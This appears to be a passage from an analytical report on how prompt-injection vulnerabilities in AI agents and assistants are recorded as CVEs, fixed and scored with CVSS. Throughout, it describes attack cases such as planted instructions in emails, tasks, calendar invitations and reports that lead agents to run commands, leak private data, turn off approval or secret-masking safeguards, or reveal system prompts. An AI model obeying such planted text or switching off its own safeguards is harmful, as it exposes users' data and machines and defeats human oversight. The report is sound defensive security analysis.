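| LangAlpha (CVE-2026-109440) | October 2026, VulnCheck | CWE-1427 | Code runs in the agent's workspace; theft of secrets | Up to 2026.09.07; no fix listed | None recorded |

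The clearest fixes are to permissions and approvals. Vibe-Trading's agent reads documents and web pages. The vulnerable versions had no list of permitted commands and did not ask the user for approval, so any command the model wrote went straight to the operating system. Developers know how to add both protections, although the bug in Cursor shows that a list of approved commands can help an attacker.

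LangAlpha's record describes almost the same omission and lists no fixed version. Its supplier could add the missing checks without waiting for a better model, so the lack of a fix doesn't make the flaw unpatchable. Vanna (CVE-2024-5565), the library that ran chart code written by a model, also had this kind of flaw. The model's susceptibility led to serious harm in all three products because they were designed to run whatever it produced.

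Other products gave untrusted text too much authority. DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent, looked for instruction files and loaded what it found into the prompt. The software is open source, so its CVE record names the function responsible and links to the code change. Few of the other records let a developer read exactly what the update did.

Vikunja, a project management program, has a component called veans that gives a coding agent information about its tasks. Before version 2.7.1, veans copied project titles and task descriptions word for word into the part of the prompt that the agent treated as authoritative. The natural repair is to move them elsewhere in the prompt. But the agent has to read a task to do it, so a malicious task may still influence the agent, though probably less often.

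Eclipse Theia's supplier had an easier problem, because Theia doesn't need to take system instructions from an untrusted repository. Refusing to load the template files removes that route completely. The same broad description, "untrusted text reached the instructions", can therefore apply both to a flaw that was completely fixed and to one where the fix only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

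Millie, a chatbot from the company 1millionbot, is the case where an update most likely strengthened a filter or system prompt. INCIBE, which assigned the ID, describes a way of phrasing questions that made the chatbot return prohibited information or do unrelated work at the supplier's expense. The record doesn't include technical details of the fix. Chatbots usually rely on the model or a filter to stay on permitted subjects, so "fixed" probably means that the reported phrasing no longer works, though a different one might.

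The fix for GitLab, which companies use to store and manage source code, is hard to classify. According to its 2025 CVE record, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, GitLab's name for a discussion of a bug or task. The record links to an internal GitLab page and a HackerOne report for further detail, but both require permission to read. GitLab may have blocked the route by which data left, restricted what the AI feature could read or just reworded a prompt, and customers who install the fixed version don't know which.

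At least three records under CWE-1427 besides Windsurf's list no fix. They cover LangAlpha, an installer from Johnson Controls, and OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant reveals its hidden system prompt to logged-in users. Security companies assigned the IDs for Windsurf, LangAlpha and REMS, while Johnson Controls assigned its own. A supplier has more reason than an outside company to wait for a fix before it publishes a record. Four records are too few to establish a pattern, but if suppliers usually wait, a catalogue built mainly from their reports makes prompt injection look more fixable than it is.

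### Ordinary bugs with an injection attached

Many of these flaws are ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, as the ones in Cursor and Codex CLI were. Lavish, an editor for web documents that works with AI agents, is a clear example. It runs a small server on the user's computer. Before version 0.1.43, that server didn't check who was sending it requests, so a website the user visited could read files from the computer and, in some cases, add text to an agent's instructions.

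The record lists four weakness types, three of which have nothing to do with language models. If the server checks where each request comes from, the website can neither read the files nor reach the agent, even if the model's judgement doesn't improve. This repair is as permanent as the one to the clinic's search box.

At least one record under CWE-1427 may not concern a language model. Johnson Controls used the entry for its EasyIO installer but listed the attack as "Search Order Hijacking", in which a program loads an attacker's file instead of the intended one. The usual entry for that is CWE-427, so the extra digit may be a typo, but the record has no further description that would confirm this.

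The many ordinary bugs in these records are good news for the suppliers, who can fix them, but they are weaker evidence about prompt injection in general. The CVE rules favour flaws with a definite security impact in a particular product, so a missing permission check is more likely to get an ID than a model's general tendency to follow planted text.

### Successive records for one product

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a library of tools that developers can give their agents, had three prompt-injection records in less than three months. The first, CVE-2026-18733, came out on 3 August 2026. The library's shell tool runs operating-system commands and is supposed to ask a person first. A crafted prompt could make the model switch on an option for running unattended, and the tool would then run commands without asking. Version 0.8.0 fixed this.

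Amazon published CVE-2026-78379 on 25 August, 22 days later. It concerned a tool that runs Python code and also asks for consent. A crafted prompt could use another tool in the library, which calls several tools in one batch, to pass along the same option. The attacker could again run code on the agent's machine without anyone's approval. Developers who had installed 0.8.0 now needed 0.8.5.

CVE-2026-115415, dated 28 October, describes a flaw in a tool that shows an agent the settings of the machine it runs on. The tool normally masks passwords and access keys, but a crafted prompt could turn the masking off. Version 0.8.6 fixed the flaw.

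The model could turn off all three safeguards. Only the developer or the user should be able to turn off a safeguard that exists because the model may be following an attacker's instructions. Amazon can enforce that in ordinary code, tool by tool, and the descriptions suggest that it did. The separate IDs satisfy the Independently Fixable test, since version 0.8.0 contained the first fix but not the second. But a customer who saw only the first record had no way to know that other tools in the library had the same design mistake.

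GitLab has a longer series of records. After the private-issue leak in February 2025, GitLab published CVE-2026-15077 on 29 July 2026 for a flaw in how its AI code-review feature processed untrusted content. The flaw could show a user information from projects they had no right to see, and versions 19.1.3 and 19.2.1 fixed it. On 13 October, it published CVE-2026-96893 for a flaw that could let a user insert content into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make the agent run commands in other users' names.

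The affected range in the October record begins at version 19.1 and includes both versions that fixed the July flaw. An administrator who installed 19.2.1 to fix that flaw was therefore running software with a different, and probably worse, injection flaw. They needed 19.2.8 or later to fix both. July's record was accurate because it covered only one way of reaching unauthorised projects, which GitLab had fixed.

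A series like this doesn't necessarily mean a product is worse than its competitors. GitLab's own staff found both 2026 flaws, which suggests the company was looking for them. A competitor with no records may have a safer design or may not have looked for flaws.

### When a fixed version is wrong or not enough

A clinic's scanner can also close a ticket too early because the version data is wrong. On 4 November 2025, Salesforce published two records for its Agentforce Vibes extension, an AI tool for programmers. CVE-2025-64320 covers code injection, which version 3.2.0 fixes. CVE-2025-64321 covers changes to configuration files. Its description lists versions before 3.3.0 as affected, but the record's product-matching data, which scanners can read, stops at 3.2.0.

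A scanner that relied on those data would treat version 3.2.0 as safe from both flaws, although the second one affects it according to the description. Salesforce's records for another programming tool, Anypoint Code Builder, contain the same kind of mismatch, with 1.12.1 in the description and 1.11.6 in the matching data. Salesforce revised both mismatched records a week after publishing them and may have corrected one field without the other.

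Millie's record is even more confusing. INCIBE writes that 1millionbot fixed the flaws in version 3.6.0, but the version data lists 3.6.0 as affected and every other version as unaffected. A scanner that relied on this data would flag the fixed version and pass the older, vulnerable ones.

In the DeepSeek-Reasonix record, the problem is at the lower end of the version range. The researcher named version 1.17.8 in the original report, but the record's list of affected versions starts at 2.0. Someone reading "up to 2.52.0" in the description would probably assume that 1.17.8 is affected, but a scanner that compares version numbers with the list would not flag it.

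The CVE record for Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent, lists only version 1.10.7, the one Tenable tested, as affected. It marks every other version as unaffected by default, so a scanner would pass 1.10.8 even if the supplier had changed nothing. Unusually, the record also names the model, SWE-1, and the mode in which the attack worked. These details are useful because another model might respond differently to the file name used in the attack. A defender can learn little from the application's version number when the user can choose the model or the supplier can change it separately.

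Even when the version data is accurate, installing the fixed version doesn't undo an earlier attack. For the third Strands flaw, Amazon tells users to install version 0.8.6 and to replace any credentials that were on machines where an agent had loaded the affected tool. If an attacker copied a cloud access key in September, the key still works after the update. The scanner detects 0.8.6 and closes the ticket, but the clinic isn't safe until someone replaces the key.

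Updates also don't undo changes an agent has already made. A malicious task in Vikunja could make a coding agent alter a developer's files, and installing version 2.7.1 doesn't restore them. If someone used the Salesforce flaw to rewrite a configuration file, the new settings may survive the update and keep affecting what the agent does. None of these records includes advice to check for such changes, although a careful administrator would.

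The attacker's text can also remain after the patch, such as an email written to exploit EchoLeak in an employee's mailbox or a hostile task in a project list. The patched product handles that text more safely, but the next assistant the clinic connects to the same mailbox will read it too.

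## Prompt injections that get no CVE, and how many get one

On 17 November 2026, CIRCL's copy of MITRE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, listed 29 CVE records. The list includes the records for Strands, Vikunja and Millie, but omits EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the bugs in Cursor and Codex CLI because their records don't cite CWE-1427. So the true number of prompt injections with a CVE ID is higher than 29, and many others never get one.

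### The 29 records

The table groups the records by the organisation that assigned the IDs. Scores are CVSS 4.0 base scores where the record has one, and CVSS 3.1 scores otherwise. OpenHuman, a desktop assistant, is listed under GitHub because it has a public advisory there, although another organisation may have assigned its IDs.

| Assigner | Records | Products | Base scores | Records with a fix |
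|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 6 | Agents, assistants and add-ons: Vibe-Trading, LangAlpha, MoviePilot, REMS, Context7, Vikunja | 2.1 to 8.7 | 2 |
| GitHub | 5 | Open-source software: OpenHuman (two records), Lavish, nnU-Net, MCP Calculate Server | 7.2 to 9.8 | 5 |
| Salesforce | 4 | Programming tools | 5.3 for one record, from CISA | 4 |
| Amazon | 3 | Strands, a toolkit for agents | 5.9 to 9.2 | 3 |
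| GitLab | 3 | GitLab, a code platform | 4.3 to 7.3 | 3 |
| Eclipse Foundation | 2 | Theia, a programming environment | 8.4 for both | 2 |
| Microsoft | 1 | Edge for iOS, a browser | 5.4 | 1 |
| VulDB | 1 | DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent | 5.3 | 1 |
| INCIBE | 1 | Millie, a chatbot | 8.7 | 1, with conflicting version data |
| HCL | 1 | AION, an AI platform | 4.3 | 0 |
| Johnson Controls | 1 | EasyIO installer | 8.6 | 0 |
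| Tenable | 1 | Windsurf, a code editor | – | 0 |

About half of the records (15) are for programming tools and code platforms. Four are for software that gives agents tools, nine are for other AI products, and one is for the Johnson Controls installer, which may not involve a language model. Programming tools may be the largest group because they can run commands, so an injection does obvious damage. Many are also open source, which makes their flaws easier for outsiders to find. Of the 25 scores used for the ranges in the table, 15 are 7.0 or higher, the threshold for "High".

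Of the 29 records, 22 list a fix. Suppliers and the open-source projects in the GitHub row account for 20 records, 18 of which list a fix. Security companies and INCIBE, which reported flaws in other organisations' products, account for the other nine, four of which list a fix. The gap fits the suspicion that suppliers wait for a fix before they publish, but the numbers are small, and VulnCheck may take on cases because a supplier has not responded.

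The list is growing quickly. A copy of MITRE's entry from May 2026 had seven records, and GCVE's copies had 11 in July and 19 in mid-October. A few people who decide to look can change the total noticeably, so the growth doesn't mean that products are getting worse. VulnCheck published its first record on the list in August and had six by mid-November. The same three researchers found the flaws in LangAlpha and in MoviePilot, a media-library program.

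Records can also appear long after a flaw becomes public. On 5 March 2026, Noma Security described how an attacker could plant instructions in Context7, which supplies coding agents with documentation. VulnCheck published the CVE record on 18 August, more than five months later. The total also depends on the database. On 23 November, six days after CIRCL's count of 29, the website vuln.today had only 17 records under MITRE's entry.

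Searching CVE records for the words "prompt injection" would produce a different list. Among 23 of the 29 records, 11 don't use the phrase in their title or description. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak doesn't use it either, so a text search could miss it. The search would also find records that have little to do with a model's judgement. The title of the record for MCP Calculate Server, which does mathematics for AI agents, mentions prompt injection, but the flaw was that the server ran mathematical expressions as code without checking them. Anyone who could send it an expression could exploit the flaw, with or without a model.

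Neither method measures how common prompt injection is. If David C is right about the cause, nearly every product that gives outside text to a language model is susceptible to some degree. The records cover only cases where somebody found a harmful consequence in a particular product and reported it, and a CNA then numbered it and chose this weakness type. GCVE's October copy of MITRE's entry also shows that these records are a small part of the catalogue. Microsoft had published 3,924 CVE records in the previous 180 days, and only the one for Edge was on the list.

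### Maugeri's survey of the catalogue

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) classified about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 directly, without relying on weakness types. He built an "actor-critic" system of AI agents, in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system sorted the CVEs into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI, then matched the adversarial ones to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

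About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of these, 1.05% of the total, were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in the software that developers use to build and run models. The other third, 0.52% of the total or about 670 CVEs, involved adversarial AI, meaning attacks on the model itself. Maugeri found that disclosures of this kind had increased since 2024.

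When Maugeri presented the study on 17 October 2025, CWE-1427 had only two of its current records, one for GitLab and one for Windsurf. The gap between two and 670 suggests that anyone who searches only for CWE-1427 will miss a large part of the subject. It doesn't directly measure how many prompt injections have the wrong label, because adversarial AI also includes attacks such as poisoning a model's training data, and Maugeri's data begin more than three years before MITRE published CWE-1427.

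The figure of 670 is sensitive to small errors because adversarial AI is rare in the catalogue. If the system wrongly put one in 200 of the other CVEs into this category, it would add about 640 false cases, almost as many as it reported in total. The system probably also misses real cases, since a one-sentence description like EchoLeak's gives a classifier little information. Maugeri recommends adding the full text of advisories and related CWE entries, and using more advanced language models.

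He also found that some categories in NIST's taxonomy had few CVEs, and called for more research and more detailed reporting on those categories. That might not be enough, because a CNA that regards an attack as a normal property of machine learning won't assign an ID, however well a researcher documents it.

### NVIDIA's argument against CVE IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025) argues for leaving most of these attacks out of the catalogue. It describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and uses. When someone proposes a CVE for a model, it argues, the problem is usually in that other software, which should get the ID. It treats tampered weights and poisoned datasets as supply-chain security problems. Statistical behaviours, such as memorising training data or giving way to hostile prompts, are in its view not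 vulnerabilities under the CVE definition, and the application has to guard against them.

NVIDIA proposes deciding whether a model should have a CVE ID by asking whether it has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is specific enough to that model that an ID would help users identify and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack.

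The argument relies on a comparison with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses carefully built queries to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed. The application gets the CVE because it is at fault for letting the attacker write the queries.

The 29 records mostly fit this view, and none lists a language model as the affected product. nnU-Net, a program for analysing images, had an automated workflow that passed any GitHub user's bug report to an agent running Anthropic's Claude. A hostile report could misdirect the agent, which was able to comment on reports and relabel them. nnU-Net received the CVE ID, and its developers fixed the flaw in version 2.4.1. OpenHuman's software treated anything its agent did in the background as already approved, so a planted email could make the agent send messages without asking the user. In both cases, the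 ID identified the software whose developers could fix the flaw, and an ID for the model would have added little.

The argument is weaker when the model's behaviour is the only cause of the harm, as with the planted email that makes an assistant leave a bank's fraud warning out of its summary. NVIDIA would still blame the application for failing to detect or limit hostile input. But giving the application a CVE ID would flag a product that its supplier doesn't know how to fix, and NVIDIA objects to IDs for models for much the same reason.

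The assistant's developer has no equivalent of a parameterised query, so the comparison with SQL fails here too. The CVE Program's rules allow an ID for a flaw that nobody can fix, although NVIDIA also describes CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses".

NVIDIA's question about the model's "intended inference function" could mean two things. If the function is only to calculate an output from the weights, the model can never fail, and no evidence would justify a CVE ID. If the function is to summarise mail accurately, the model failed, and an attacker corrupted information that the user relied on.

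Whether the issue is specific to one model is also less clear than NVIDIA suggests. All current models are susceptible, but Gray Swan found such large differences between them in its tests that a customer could greatly reduce the risk by changing models. A CVE record can't show these differences well, because it marks each version as affected or unaffected, and every model would be affected. This seems a better reason than NVIDIA's for not assigning CVE numbers to general susceptibility.

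NVIDIA allows one exception. An ID may be worthwhile if someone deliberately poisons a model's training data so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because the result is a reproducible flaw in a particular set of weights. By the same reasoning, the exception should also cover accidental flaws with these properties. Suppose a model's April release reliably follows instructions in spreadsheet cells, while its March release ignores them. Customers could use an ID for the April release to identify the version to avoid, whether or not anyone intended the flaw.

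Millie comes closest to a real test. According to INCIBE's description, the attacker got around restrictions trained into the model. 1millionbot could limit how much of its OpenAI account a stranger can use, but its only options against the forbidden answers were a better filter, prompt or model. INCIBE assigned the CVE ID to the chatbot, as NVIDIA would recommend. The record doesn't identify the model, so another company using the same model can't tell whether the attack would work on its own chatbot.

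### Hosted products and the Gemini calendar flaw

All 29 records give version numbers. A hosted service such as Copilot often has no version numbers that customers can see, and its supplier can fix a flaw for everyone before it becomes public. The CVE rules allow an ID in such cases, but because no customer has to act, the case for assigning one depends largely on whether the supplier thinks the flaw could have caused significant harm.

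A flaw in Google's Gemini assistant, made public in January 2026, appears to have received no CVE ID. The Hacker News reports that researchers at Miggo Security hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. Nothing happened until the recipient asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar, summarised the user's private meetings for a day and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. The user saw only a harmless reply, but under many companies' calendar settings the attacker could read the new event.

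Miggo reported the flaw before publishing it, and the attack no longer works. The Hacker News article gives no CVE ID for the flaw, although it gives IDs for five others, and none of the 29 records under CWE-1427 is for a Google product. The flaw may still have a CVE, because Google could have published a record under another weakness type.

The Gemini flaw closely resembled EchoLeak, for which Microsoft published a CVE record even though customers did not need to act. A record for the Gemini flaw could have been more useful than Microsoft's, because the attack left evidence in customers' calendars. An administrator who knew the dates when the flaw existed could have searched for unexpected events containing summaries of other meetings.

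A few other cases suggest how the large AI companies handle such flaws, though they may not reflect the companies' written policies. Microsoft assigns CVE IDs to at least some flaws in its hosted assistants, since SearchLeak has one too. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI also has an ID, but customers install that program on their own machines. OpenAI's blog describes the attack that made its Atlas browser send a resignation letter. The 29 records include nothing for Atlas or for any Anthropic product. The Hacker News mentions an attack in which a malicious plugin for Claude Code steals files after bypassing the step where a person approves the agent's actions, again without giving an ID.

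A hosted product can get a CVE ID, even if its supplier is small. Four of the five IDs in the article belong to The Librarian, a personal assistant whose flaws let attackers reach the supplier's administrator console and cloud systems.

Some findings aren't specific to one product, but a CVE record has to name at least one. For example, the security firm Praetorian showed that an assistant can leak its hidden instructions by encoding them and writing them into form fields, a technique that could work on many products. In other cases, the supplier doesn't accept that anything is wrong. Researchers at XM Cyber found ways for a user with few permissions to gain more in Google's Vertex AI, and Google said its services were "working as intended". Those flaws did not involve prompt injection, but a supplier can respond to a prompt injection report in the same way.

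### Records that NIST no longer completes

A prompt injection that does get a CVE ID may still have an incomplete record. NIST's analysts used to aim to add severity scores, product lists and other details to every CVE in the NVD, a process NIST calls enrichment. Since 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) has given priority to certain groups of CVEs. The Hacker News (2026) lists three:

- CVEs in CISA's KEV catalogue, which ITPro reports NIST aims to enrich within one business day
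- CVEs for software that the US federal government uses
- CVEs for critical software, as defined by Executive Order 14028

All other CVEs still appear in the NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority" and no date for enrichment. NIST made the change because it could not keep up with CVE submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but its backlog still grew. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there". NIST moved unenriched CVEs that had entered the NVD before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

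Many AI tools probably fall outside the priority groups. None of the 17 prompt-injection CVEs on vuln.today was in the KEV catalogue. Federal agencies may well use products from GitLab, Microsoft or Amazon, but are less likely to use LangAlpha or MoviePilot. Some agents might qualify as critical software, because the definition covers software designed to run with elevated privileges. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact CVEs.

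All but seven of the 29 records came out after the change. CIRCL takes their weakness types from the CVE records, so the new policy doesn't reduce its count. The policy matters more to an organisation whose scanner depends on the NVD. Many scanners match installed software to vulnerabilities through a standard product name called a CPE. Before the change, NVD analysts would add the CPE if the CNA had left it out. Of 22 CWE-1427 records whose full data are available, 12 have no CPE from the CNA, including those for LangAlpha, MoviePilot, Context7, Lavish and Theia. Three of the 12 identify the product by a package address instead, which only some scanners can use.

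NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already provided one. A defender could see where NVD's score for Spectre differed from Red Hat's, but for a new flaw in Strands, the NVD may show only the score from Amazon, which makes Strands. CISA fills some gaps. For example, it added a score to one of the Salesforce records the day after publication.

Mistakes may also last longer. Under the old policy, an NVD analyst would have looked at the Johnson Controls record and might have noticed that its weakness type doesn't match the attack. NIST now re-analyses an enriched record only if it knows a later change materially affects its data, so it could miss a correction like the ones Salesforce made to its version numbers.

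Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular CVE. To do so, the clinic would have to know that the CVE existed and that it had the product, and a scanner that relies on the missing CPE would not have flagged either fact.

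## How CVSS scores a prompt injection

NIST now scores fewer records itself, so defenders increasingly depend on the CNA's score. For a prompt injection, that score can vary by several points depending on how the CNA answers a few questions that FIRST wrote for ordinary software. CNAs use CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0, and many records have a score under each.

The scorer chooses a value for each of eight base metrics in version 3.1, or eleven in version 4.0. The abbreviated values form a vector, in which "AV:N", for example, means the attacker can attack over a network. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so others can see which values produced the score.

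### What the scorer has to decide

The hypothetical email assistant leaks messages when a planted email makes it load an image. Its Attack Vector is clearly Network, because anyone on the internet can send an email. The choice is less obvious when a user downloads a PDF containing hostile text and gives it to an agent on their laptop. FIRST counts tricking someone into opening a malicious document as a Local attack. If the injection gives an attacker full control of the laptop, choosing Local instead of Network lowers the CVSS 3.1 score from 8.8 to 7.8.

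Attack Complexity is Low in version 3.1 if the attacker "can expect repeatable success". It is High if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as advanced defences or a race condition (a flaw that works only when two operations run in a particular order). FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits these conditions between two metrics. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to evade. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally when the system runs, including race conditions.

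Low seems the better rating for EchoLeak's attack complexity, although High is defensible. For a High rating, FIRST has in mind defences that always stop an attacker who does nothing to get around them, whereas a crude prompt injection sometimes works. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also send it to every customer without tailoring it. The argument for High is that filters and a model's training against injections are both defences, and EchoLeak's email had to get past several defences. A scorer could use the same argument to rate nearly every prompt injection High.

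Privileges Required measures the access that attackers themselves need before the attack. It is None for a planted email, even though the assistant then acts with all of its user's permissions. If the attacker needs an account to reach a chatbot, the value is normally Low, but in version 4.0 an account that anyone can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege.

The User Interaction score depends on whether asking an assistant to summarise mail counts as an interaction. Version 3.1 offers only None and Required, and Required applies when a user has to take some action before the attack can succeed. Read literally, that includes asking for a summary. EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click", but this means only that the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent.

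Version 4.0 handles this better by dividing the Required value of User Interaction into Passive and Active. Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction, such as visiting a web page that somebody has modified to display malicious content. Asking for a summary fits this well. Active covers specific, conscious steps, such as accepting a security warning. SearchLeak would probably be Active, because the user had to click a link. If the assistant summarises the inbox every morning without being asked, the value is None, even if that feature is optional, because FIRST tells scorers to assume the configuration in which the attack works.

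In version 3.1, Scope records whether the harm crosses from one "security authority" to another. A security authority is any mechanism that controls who can access what, such as an application or an operating system. The email assistant's leak changes scope if the assistant and the mail server are separate authorities, but not if they form one service with one set of permissions.

Version 4.0 replaces Scope with two ratings of harm, one for the vulnerable system and one for any "subsequent" systems. A component that serves only the vulnerable system, such as a database used only by a smart speaker, counts as part of that system. People also open their mailbox in ordinary mail programs, which suggests that it is a subsequent system. But FIRST treats a product that serves one purpose for its customer as a single system, so a scorer could count the mailbox as part of the vulnerable system.

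The impact metrics are confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated High, Low or None. A leak of the whole inbox is High for confidentiality. Smaller leaks are harder to rate, and the rating can change the score. For example, two flaws in Open WebUI, a program for running AI models, let ordinary users read a model's system prompt because of faulty permissions rather than prompt injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45387* (2026) gives one of them 4.3. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45351* gives the other 6.5, with confidentiality rated High, but a Low rating would have made that score 4.3 too.

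FIRST says integrity covers the "trustworthiness and veracity of information". That seems to include a summary that omits the bank's fraud warning because of a planted email. But FIRST also writes that an attacker harms integrity by modifying system data without authorisation. Here the attacker has misled the user but left the bank's message unchanged in the inbox, so Low is probably the best rating. If the agent cancelled a clinic's appointments, that would also be a loss of integrity rather than availability, because availability refers to the system itself and not to its data.

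An insult in the morning summary has no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. In version 3.1, a flaw with no impact scores 0, however easily an attacker can exploit it. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) argues that bug-bounty programmes, which often set payments by CVSS rating, need a different approach for AI agents that produce harmful output while remaining technically secure.

### Six records compared

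The records under MITRE's entry for prompt injection show how CNAs have answered these questions. The table uses the 4.0 metrics and gives both scores. All six attacks have Network as their attack vector, and none of the scorers recorded harm to subsequent systems.

| Product and flaw | Complexity | Attack requirements | Privileges | User interaction | Confidentiality / integrity / availability | 4.0 | 3.1 |
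|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe-Trading: commands with full control of the machine | Low | None | None | Passive | High / High / High | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| LangAlpha: code in a sandbox, theft of secrets | Low | None | None | Passive | High / High / High | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Strands: passwords and keys revealed | Low | Present | None | Active | High / None / None | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasonix: commands through planted instructions | Low | None | None | Passive | Low / Low / Low | 5.3 | 6.3 |
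| REMS: system prompt revealed | Low | None | Low | None | Low / None / None | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Vikunja: altered code or commands | High | Present | Low | Passive | Low / Low / None | 2.1 | 3.7 |

In Vibe-Trading, DeepSeek-Reasonix and Vikunja, planted text can make an agent run commands, yet the CVSS 4.0 scores range from 2.1 to 8.7. Some of that range reflects real differences between the flaws. Vibe-Trading's commands run with full control of the machine, and an attacker needs write access to a Vikunja project. But VulDB rated all three impacts for DeepSeek-Reasonix as Low, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands of their choice on a user's computer.

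Most of the gap between the Vibe-Trading and Vikunja scores comes from the impact ratings. VulnCheck scored both, so the gap doesn't come from two organisations scoring differently. With all three impacts rated High and the other metrics unchanged, Vikunja's CVSS 3.1 score would rise from 3.7 to 7.1. The record gives no reason why the commands would do so little damage. VulnCheck may have assumed that the coding agent had safeguards, such as asking before it runs a command.

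### The 3.1 formula and a leaked system prompt

Version 3.1 assigns a number to each answer and combines the numbers in a formula. For the metrics that matter here, the values are:

- Attack Vector: Network 0.85, Local 0.55
- Attack Complexity: Low 0.77, High 0.44
- Privileges Required: None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68 if the scope changes)
- User Interaction: None 0.85, Required 0.62
- Each impact: High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0

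NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. With C, I and A for the three impacts, the scorer first computes:

- B = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

If the scope is unchanged, the remaining steps are:

- Impact = 6.42 × B
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability

If the scope changes, they are:

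- Impact = 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)^15
- Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The base score can't exceed 10, and the scorer rounds it up to one decimal place.

CVE-2026-126767 is the flaw in REMS, whose chat assistant reveals its hidden system prompt to a logged-in user who tells it to ignore its rules. VulnCheck assumed a Network attack with Low complexity, Low privileges, no user interaction and an unchanged scope. Only confidentiality is affected, and its rating is Low, so B is 0.22 and Impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 2.84. Impact and Exploitability add up to 4.25, which rounds up to 4.3, in the "Medium" band.

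If anyone could have used the assistant without an account, the score would have been 5.3. The calculation is the same whether the leak comes from a model's susceptibility to prompt injection or a programmer's mistake. The Open WebUI flaw that also scored 4.3 was an ordinary permission bug, which the supplier fixed in a new version.

### Why EchoLeak has scores of 9.3 and 7.5

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (Critical), while NVD scored it 7.5 (High). The simplest way to get 7.5 for data theft is to assume a low-complexity network attack that needs no account or user interaction and causes a High loss of confidentiality, but no loss of integrity or availability. B is then 0.56, which makes Impact 3.60. Adding the Exploitability of 3.89 gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5.

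No single change to those answers produces 9.3, but changing the scope and adding a Low loss of integrity does. B becomes 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.657, and Impact becomes 4.72. Adding the same Exploitability and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3. Changing only one of the two answers gives an intermediate score:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| No loss of integrity | 7.5 | 8.6 |
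| Low loss of integrity | 8.2 | 9.3 |

On this reading, Microsoft and NVD agreed on how easy the attack was and how serious the data theft was. They disagreed about whether Copilot and the files it reads share a security authority, and whether the attacker had tampered with anything. Both positions are reasonable. Copilot reads data that belongs to Outlook and other programs, but Microsoft runs them all as one service. The attacker changed none of the employee's documents but controlled part of Copilot's answer.

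Other metric values can also produce 9.3. Counting the employee's question to Copilot as required user interaction lowers the score, but rating the loss of integrity High raises it back to 9.3. So when two organisations disagree, the vector matters more than the number.

A stricter scorer could go well below 7.5. If the scorer starts from the simplest version of NVD's answers but counts the employee's question as user interaction, the score drops to 6.5. If the scorer also rates attack complexity as High because of Microsoft's filters, it drops to 5.3. Scorers who agree on what happened could therefore rate EchoLeak anywhere from "Medium" to "Critical".

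*NIST IR 8409* (2022) describes a test that compared scores from the CVSS version 3 formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. They differed by an average of only 0.13 points. The test supports the formula's conversion of a vector into a number, but it doesn't help a scorer choose the right vector for a language model.

### The lookup method in CVSS 4.0

FIRST abandoned the formula in version 4.0. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the metrics allow about 15 million vectors, which the designers sorted into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups and ranked them by severity.

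According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, the scorer first sorts the answers into six "equivalence sets", each covering a few related metrics and divided into two or three levels. For example, CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* combines attack vector, privileges and user interaction. An attack is at the top level if it works over a network, without privileges and without user interaction. It is at the bottom level if it requires physical access or meets none of those conditions, and at the middle level otherwise.

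The other sets cover complexity and attack requirements, harm to the vulnerable system, harm to subsequent systems, the maturity of known exploits, and the importance of the affected data to the customer. The six levels together identify one of the 270 groups, which CVSS calls MacroVectors. A calculator looks up the group's score and lowers it slightly if the vector is less severe than the worst one in the group.

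The REMS leak is at the middle level of the first set because the attacker needs an account. It has low complexity, no attack requirements and no High impacts. Its group has a score of 5.3, and no downward adjustment applies. DeepSeek-Reasonix is in the same group, but it requires passive user interaction instead of an account.

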